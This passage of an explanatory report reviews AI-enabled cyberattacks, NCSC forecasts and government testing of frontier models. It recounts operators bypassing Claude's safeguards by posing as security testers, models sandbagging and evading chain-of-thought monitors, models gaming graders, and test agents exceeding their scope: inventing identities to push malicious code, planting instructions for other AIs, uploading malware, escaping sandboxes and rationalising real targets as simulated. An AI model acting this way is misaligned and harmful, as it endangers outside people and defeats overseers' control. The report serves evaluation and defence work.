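| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar tools |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences don't keep up |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish |
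| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (No example) |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |

"Unlikely" means roughly a three in ten chance, which is higher than many readers would assume.

Probability is different from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might put the chance of an event at 30% after studying several reliable sources, or might give the same figure with almost no evidence. Some assessments therefore rate confidence separately as low, moderate or high. The NCSC's 2025 assessment warns that "technical surprise is likely" but doesn't rate confidence, so readers can't tell which of its forecasts have the best support.

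### The espionage campaign of 2025

Four months after the NCSC published its forecasts, Anthropic detected a spying operation that relied heavily on Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operation worked and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002.

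The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that each looked harmless on its own, then gave them to several copies of Claude. The model scanned networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. It did most of this with standard, freely available security tools. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

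Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The company inferred the AI's share from the number, speed and pattern of requests, but it didn't define a unit of work, and the share depends on which unit is used. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which puts the human share of the time between about 1% and 14%. The human share would be much larger if it were measured by decisions that could have stopped the attack. Ordinary hacking software also does nearly all the work by volume, since a program can scan thousands of machines unattended.

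Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other companies could look for, and gave no evidence for attributing the attack to China. It notified authorities, but its report cites no government that confirmed the findings. Outside researchers were "much more measured" about the campaign's significance, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database (2025), and some questioned the claim that the attack was 90% autonomous. Anthropic's report recommends that defenders try using AI, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* (2025) pointed out that AI companies might benefit if defenders came to rely on it too.

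But Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report is fairly good evidence that a real group got Claude to do much of the hacking, but much weaker evidence for the precise figure of 80–90%.

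### Attacks with AI in 2026

The security company Gambit Security found that a hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* (2026), the hacker worked alone and wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the government's computers. The hacker averaged about 32 prompts per session, so an AI can run most of the commands in an attack while a person directs it closely.

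Even in this case, the accounts differ on how many people carried out the breach. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) attributes it to a small group rather than one person. If AI let one person do a team's work, that would be stronger evidence of uplift than a breach by a team.

Many more attackers have since adopted this way of working through ARTEX, the subject of the FBI's notice. A programmer released it in July 2026 as a free tool for authorised security testing. It relies on outside AI models and divides an operator's instructions among several agents. Attackers have used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The programmer took it down in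 October, but copies and a commercial edition remain available.

The most serious cases that iAfrica lists include these:

- Attackers used access gained through a ConnectWise backup service to try to enter more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they compromised. Microsoft attributed the attack to a China-aligned group.
- A Chinese espionage group known as Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, according to the security firm CrowdStrike.
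- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

As far as anyone knows, the attackers succeeded against roughly 7% of their targets in the first case and 4–5% in the second. Such figures are easy to misread. In the ConnectWise case, Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access" to the 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that 2,250 was the number of attempted sign-ins.

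Amazon set up decoy systems and, between 3 October and 5 November, recorded agents hunting for passwords to commercial AI services. Attackers used the stolen access to run further searches. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, but couldn't verify the agents' reports of successes elsewhere. Amazon's caution seems wise because Claude invented results during the GTG-1002 campaign.

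The evidence is thinner for an attack that disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that it was "AI-enabled", citing the "speed and nature of the activity", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Speed alone doesn't show that AI was used, because ordinary attack software is also fast. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the government hadn't identified the AI tools or completed a forensic investigation when he spoke. Burnham may well have had better evidence that he couldn't reveal, but so far the public has only the government's claim that AI was used.

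### How the NCSC's forecasts have held up

The NCSC correctly predicted that AI hacking tools would spread. It expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on AI security-testing tools and sell the result as a service. ARTEX is such a tool, though it was free and its creator says it was never meant for crime. The 2025 assessment also expected most groups to adapt existing models rather than build their own. The NCSC has since seen Russian hackers retraining open-source models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

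The forecast that AI would improve familiar methods rather than create new ones also appears accurate. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but the weaknesses they exploited weren't new. The agency found that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The NCSC's forecast that attacks would almost certainly become more frequent overall is harder to check. The agency counted 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* reports that the NCSC counted 204 in its previous annual review, and that in April its chief executive, Richard Horne, called the number "fairly steady". A real fall of 60% would be hard to reconcile with the forecast, but the two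 figures may not count the same things. The NCSC also handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). In addition, the count of 80 ends just before the reported rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Apart from cases where agents acted against outside organisations during tests, the documented attacks don't clearly contradict the NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely, because people chose the targets or gave the orders. The NCSC's reasoning now looks weaker than the forecast itself. It expected that skilled humans would "need to remain in the loop", but the Astra models broke into Zero Energy without any. If criminals did the same to a real company in 2027, that wouldn't by itself show that the forecast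 was bad, since events the NCSC calls unlikely should happen about three times in ten. Outsiders can judge its accuracy only over many forecasts.

In November 2026 the NCSC looked ahead to 2028 in its annual review. It also published a new report on AI-enabled threats alongside the review, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes the review's assessment that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks up data until the victim pays.) The techUK summary uses "likely" instead. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means a chance of 80–90%, while "likely" means 55–75%.

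Other governments have published less precise warnings. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), for example, advises leaders that attackers can use newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale. The FBI's notice on ARTEX is more useful as evidence because it covers particular attacks and the tools used in them, but it isn't a forecast.

### The sparse public record on weapons

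A 2024 report to the president by the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that AI could, over time, change how accessible chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are and how likely they are to succeed. It also warned that gaps in biological and chemical security rules, combined with AI, could make dangerous research outcomes, including accidental ones, more likely. The report was a forecast, and it predates all the models that beat experts on AISI's chemistry test.

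More recent public evidence comes from AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press article carried by WDBO. That statement doesn't establish that the user intended harm, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask some of the same questions. Anthropic also cautioned that the cases it publishes are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

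The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic can't simply publish the conversations in biology cases, because they might help someone else build a weapon. A government that received the information could at least confirm that it had investigated and found a real threat. A prosecution would be better still, because a defence lawyer could challenge the evidence of what the user intended.

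The absence of a successful AI-assisted attack with such weapons would be weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack was 1% a year before AI, and AI has doubled it. The chance of three years without an attack would fall only from 97% to 94%, so three years without one would hardly help anyone tell whether AI had made a difference. Even at 2% a year, it would take nearly 150 years to reach a 95% chance of at least one attack. Governments can't wait that long for better statistics, so they have to rely on indirect evidence from written tests and laboratory trials.

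### Hidden use and uncertain credit

Cyberattacks happen often enough to be counted, but investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved. An exploit written by a model may look just like one written by a person. Attackers can also use AI to plan, translate or research without leaving any sign of it on the victim's network.

A rise in reported AI attacks can reflect better detection. Suppose attackers use AI in 400 attacks a year and investigators recognise it in 100 of them. If investigators learn to recognise it in 200, the reported number will double even though the attackers have changed nothing. Better detection may explain part of the rise since September, because investigators can look for traces of a popular tool like ARTEX more easily than for private use of a chatbot. Officials could also overcount AI attacks if they start to assume that every fast attack used AI.

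Even when AI was clearly involved, the record doesn't show what would have happened without it. The hacker who broke into the Mexican agencies might have done it more slowly without AI, or might have failed at the first one. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, while the NCSC found that tools of this kind gave attackers nothing that ordinary threat actors lacked. Both may be right, because a technique that is routine for experienced criminals can be too hard for a beginner without AI. To measure uplift, researchers would need to know how skilled the attackers were, but most of them haven't been identified.

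CyberScoop (2026) reports that Anthropic's September findings suggest AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Anthropic's cases included Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. These cases show that fairly inexperienced people can now do serious hacking work, but Anthropic sees only its own users, so it can't know what the best state hackers are doing with private models.

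### Where real attacks match the tests

Real attacks support several findings from the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused exploit-writing tasks whose wording didn't suggest a crime. GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers, and the FBI saw no guardrails on DeepSeek's models when attackers used the same excuse. AISI found that a DeepSeek model could do some tasks for a small fraction of the price of a leading closed model, and the FBI says low cost is one reason DeepSeek's Flash models are popular with ARTEX users.

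Irregular's tests suggested that models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. ARTEX is consistent with this finding, since it produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms. But the FBI warns that ARTEX can finish an attack before defenders organise a response. The quickest intrusions took less than three hours, while the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five. The attackers had presumably picked easier targets.

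Tests and real attacks differ most in how well the targets are defended. In AISI's latest test, models found new ways into a well-defended network, while most successful attacks on British organisations still use known flaws, weak passwords or deception. Criminals rarely need the best model to get into badly protected companies, so this difference doesn't mean the test exaggerated what the models can do.

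Tests of frontier models may therefore give early warning of attacks that become common only once inexpensive models without safeguards have the same ability. Governments could learn more about the danger in the next few months by connecting inexpensive models to tools like ARTEX and running them against networks with ordinary, imperfect security.

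## Measurement errors and accidents during testing

A tool like ARTEX can enable a general-purpose model to carry out attacks quickly. Government test results also depend on how well testers equip a model, so a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### Under-elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and under-elicitation means doing too little of this. Tools matter because a model that can run its own code can use error messages to fix its mistakes, while a model without tools has to get the code right the first time. Instructions matter because, unless testers have told it to keep going, an agent may stop halfway to ask a question that nobody is there to answer. A larger computing budget lets the agent try more approaches and recover from more failed attempts.

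The effect can be large. AISI's larger token budget raised the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, anyone who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated the same models by about 13 months of progress.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success at a task proves a model has at least that much ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Suppose a model would succeed in 20% of runs with good tools and instructions, but in only 2% with poor ones. The chance that it fails all ten runs of a test is 11% with the good set-up and 82% with the poor one. Repeating the poor test doesn't help much, because even 50 runs would leave a 36% chance of no success.

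Outside testers often have limited access to a model and little time before its release, while attackers can spend months on it and share what works. Testers can narrow this gap by raising the budget until scores stop improving. AISI has released a tool, optstop, to save money on such tests. It keeps testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

More elicitation doesn't always make a test more realistic. A score that depends on expert engineers and 50 million tokens per task may overstate what a novice with a cheap subscription could achieve. Testers should use the threat model to decide how much to help the AI. If the threat is a state or a well-funded criminal group, they should give the AI nearly all the help they can think of.

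### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would have to recognise when it is being tested. Tests can contain clues, such as a made-up company or a computer with no real users. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an isolated agent can find such clues, but not how often models use them to change their scores.

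There is stronger evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, than that they do so without being told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on tests undetected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI mostly found this by telling the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. Still, the results give testers who rely on reading a model's chain of thought less reason to trust that reasoning.

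Testers first search what the model writes for remarks about tests, grades or monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such remarks "verbalized metagaming". It treats acting on these thoughts in a way that undermines the result as a separate and more serious matter. Counting remarks misses anything the model doesn't write down, so testers also use other methods. For example, they can briefly train a suspect model on correct answers. A large jump in its score after so little training suggests that it already had the ability.

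In 2025, AISI used an auditing game to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. In this kind of game, one team prepares a set of models, some of which underperform deliberately, and a second team tries to identify which ones do. Because the first team already knows which they are, researchers can count how often each method is wrong.

Testers can also change the evidence a model sees and check whether its behavior changes. Anthropic (2026) did this after its model Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The company reran the model from points partway through the record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same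 computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In July, the company had said that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the simulation, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the model wrote.

Evaluation awareness can make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be elsewhere, as well as better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on a real network.

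Sandbagging can't explain a high score, so it gives no reason to doubt the Astra models' success on Zero Energy. It could explain a low score, but a more common reason is probably that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The problem is much more serious for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent obeys its limits, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it is being tested. AISI acknowledges this limitation in its own tests of whether models sabotage work.

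### Cheating

Success proves ability only if the model did the task as intended. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. They distinguish two kinds:

- **Solution contamination**, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer. GPT-5 did this by looking up published walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges.
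- **Grader gaming**, in which the model satisfies the automatic marker without doing the task. In one test, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with random data until it crashed, and the marker gave it credit.

In 2025 CAISI searched its old test records with an AI tool and had people check the successful cases. Models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The Cybench rate is too small to matter much, but the CVE-Bench rate could seriously distort a model's score. If a model passed 20% of its attempts and 4.8% of all attempts were passes by cheating, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false. Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. Every model CAISI checked had tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, though no guess was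 right.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's hacking tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating didn't consistently increase or decrease with capability, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

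Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned it in their chain of thought. AISI therefore uses a second model to search the records, and its staff also read the records behind its published results. They know of no successful cheating in those results. This checking is slow, and testers with only a few days before a release may not have time for it. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

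OpenAI built a test to tempt models into cheating. It took the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and hid a second flag in the test software, where it was easier to reach. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these planted shortcuts in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI chose problems that were nearly impossible, so 55.4% isn't a typical rate of cheating. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that the test had only two planted targets and provides little evidence about other situations.

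In one case from AISI's cheating study, a configuration mistake had made a hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. The case now looks like a warning, because a much more serious incident began four days after AISI published this account on 21 July 2026.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

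On 25 July AISI started a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, testing seven models over 122 runs. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, according to OpenAI (2026). AISI deliberately gave them access to the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

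AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages meant to trick them into running malicious code, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

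GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI reports that the model reused a credential another company's agent had left in public, and that it tried to connect a server inside the test to the public internet. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, although some had a limited effect outside the test.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found the malicious code, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026). The alert also depended on the agent's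 use of Tor, and AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent had sent only ordinary web traffic.

The totals imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in one of its 35. These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often the models would go out of bounds again, because the runs weren't independent. Agents used what earlier agents had left behind, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan.

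AISI believes the agents were simply trying to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But this isn't a full explanation, since some agents with the correct instructions also went out of bounds.

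AISI also blames its own decisions. The instructions named the systems that the agents could attack, but didn't say how they could use the internet or tell them not to deceive people. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, which is the hardest omission to excuse because AISI already knew that a model had used an outside service to attack its test systems.

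John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested another possible cause, The Decoder reports: models learn separate habits for different kinds of task. If a cyber test resembles training exercises that rewarded only finishing the task, the model may pursue that goal without the restraint it learned elsewhere. This is still a hypothesis, but it would help explain why a model that behaves well in ordinary use might behave badly in a hacking test.

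In August AISI promised to control which parts of the internet its agents could reach, and to grant access only when testers could justify it. It also promised to monitor tests live, with the ability to block agents' actions, and to check that agents could solve each task in the intended way. AISI's search of past tests for similar behaviour covers nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

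AISI kept the internet disconnected for Zero Energy, which suggests it has put some of these changes into practice. But the configuration error in that test shows its new checks don't catch every mistake.

### Permitted access, accidental access and escape

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their test environment. In tests run by Irregular, the contractor that evaluated GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. OpenAI describes one case in which the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model mistook the site for part of the exercise, broke into it through a basic flaw, and used login details it found.

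Anthropic has disclosed four similar incidents, all in tests built by one partner. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* identifies the partner as Irregular. The instructions in each test told Claude it had no internet access. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from points in the recorded run.

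Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of these incidents. It then discovered that it had missed a set of records, which contained the fourth. A search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's testing before release hadn't predicted any of the incidents, partly because it had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

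In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, also in July 2026, agents actually escaped during the company's own hacking tests. They communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, then got into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

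These incidents call for different safeguards. Preventing an escape requires stronger isolation. Preventing an accidental connection takes something simpler, such as checking from inside the test environment before each run that the internet is unreachable. Where testers allow access on purpose, they need clear rules and a way to enforce them. Speaking about the incidents, Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

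### Realistic tests and sealed tests

AISI had good reasons to allow internet access. Real attackers download tools and look things up, and an agent that can't do this may fail at a task it could complete with internet access. Testers can install tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. A sealed environment may also make the test easier for the agent to detect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in the Scientific American article.

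An open internet connection puts outsiders at risk and makes cheating easier. CAISI names internet access as a common cause of solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer online instead of working it out. A test with full access can therefore be more realistic but less accurate.

Testers have options between full internet access and none. They can allow a short list of websites, or keep local copies of the software that agents usually download. They can also let the agent work freely inside the range but block unexpected outgoing traffic. Sealing a test completely matters little if the model succeeds anyway, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. But if the model fails, testers can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill or just a tool.

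Live monitoring makes a more open test safer, but it has to examine what an agent does as well as what it writes. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents, new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated.

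How quickly testers detect an incident also matters. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as warning that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Testers who switch such filters off inside the range could still apply them to anything the agent sends outside it.

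### Whether GPT-6 Astra kept within its assigned scope

In September 2026 AISI tested for the behaviour behind its July incident. It placed models in a full simulation, where they could harm nobody, and checked whether they would attack targets outside their assignment by corrupting software those targets relied on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack, unasked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI said the model engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

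This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra respects its limits better than Sol. The two tests offered different opportunities to break the rules, though, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning to avoid another. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, but Astra may not have generalised from those tasks to an attack on a software supplier. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model. Astra may also have gone further because it suspected that it was in a simulation.

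Another possible explanation is that Astra is better at hacking. A completed attack requires both the willingness to try and the skill to succeed. Suppose both models tried in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Sol would then complete attacks in 6.3% of runs and Astra in about 29%, even though Astra was no more willing to break the rules. To separate willingness from skill, evaluators need to count failed attempts as well.

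The distinction matters to OpenAI, which has to decide whether to change how Astra behaves or concentrate on limiting what it can access. It matters less to whoever runs the next test, because a model that completes an unauthorised attack in nearly three in ten runs needs strict containment whatever the reason. Testers can't assume that a developer's own good results make containment unnecessary.

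## Access to models, legal powers and the publication of results

OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off, which let AISI measure how often the model attacked targets outside its assignment. Governments depend on such cooperation for most of their tests of closed models, so developers greatly influence what governments can find.

### What testers need from a developer

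Governments want access to models before release, but developers often keep changing a model until it launches. Results for an early version, whether reassuring or alarming, may therefore not apply to the final one.

Testers need access to both a version of the model without safeguards and the safeguards themselves. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the US government early access to both for models that advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promises computing power for the tests and staff to work alongside the testers.

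Testers also want technical detail from developers, whose staff usually know how to get the best results from a model. But companies have reasons to withhold it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that taking part in government reviews may expose them to probing questions about a model's design, training data and earlier safety tests.

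The time available limits which tests are possible. If AISI had run GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times, one after another, at the median of 42.6 hours per run, the test would have taken three weeks. Testers can do the runs at the same time, but they also have to read the records, check for cheating and retest anything the developer fixes. A month is probably enough for this work, but it is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in Massachusetts.

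Companies and governments also have secrets to protect. A company could lose its most valuable product if someone stole a model from a government computer. A government's test questions could reveal what it knows about a weapon, because they would show which steps it considers difficult. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

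### From delivery to feedback

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test by the British and American institutes in late 2024. OpenAI gave both institutes access to o1 before releasing it on 5 December. The institutes ran separate tests of its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with older models. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release, then published an overview and a longer technical report.

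A test like this measures how capable a model is, but may not reveal anything the developer needs to fix. Security tests can produce more direct feedback. In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a user, so that CAISI could learn how it worked. After the release, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined these with a method of hijacking the agent and got past its protections in about half of their attempts. A real attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

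AISI tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some of these reports led OpenAI to change the product. The arrangement worked well because the testers could try an attack, report it and then attack the repaired version.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST said at the time that the institute would also suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for telling the public about the tests and didn't include every leading developer.

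The agreements CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 cover research and testing both before and after release. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, but the public has seen the results of only some of them.

The software industry welcomed the agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that CAISI was the right body to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". He also wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to lead this testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* similarly argues that no state can match the expertise, resources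 and access the work requires. The argument is reasonable, although companies also have an interest in dealing with one tester instead of fifty.

### The June 2026 order and the voluntary cyber tests

Less than a month after the May agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the leading role in cyber testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, and others. The director of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

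Developers can then choose to ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to select "trusted partners" who will get the model early. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their systems before attackers have the same tool. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

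The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less time and still be within the order's terms. The period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Some news reports describe the period more loosely as 30 days before release.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the reduction "a game changer" because companies could do the government tests alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Sacks also said the process was meant only for models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, not every new version. Limiting the process this way would save work but could miss a series of small improvements that add up.

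The order's testing process covers only hacking. Tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks still depend on the agreements with the Commerce Department's centre and on any undisclosed arrangements.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and discussed it with companies three days later. The tests are meant to measure whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Much of the rest is unknown:

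- **The measurements.** A White House official gave no details of what the government will measure or how it will report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.
- **The threshold.** The level at which a model counts as covered is classified. Officials will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- **The participants.** The White House wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
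- **The trusted partners.** Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

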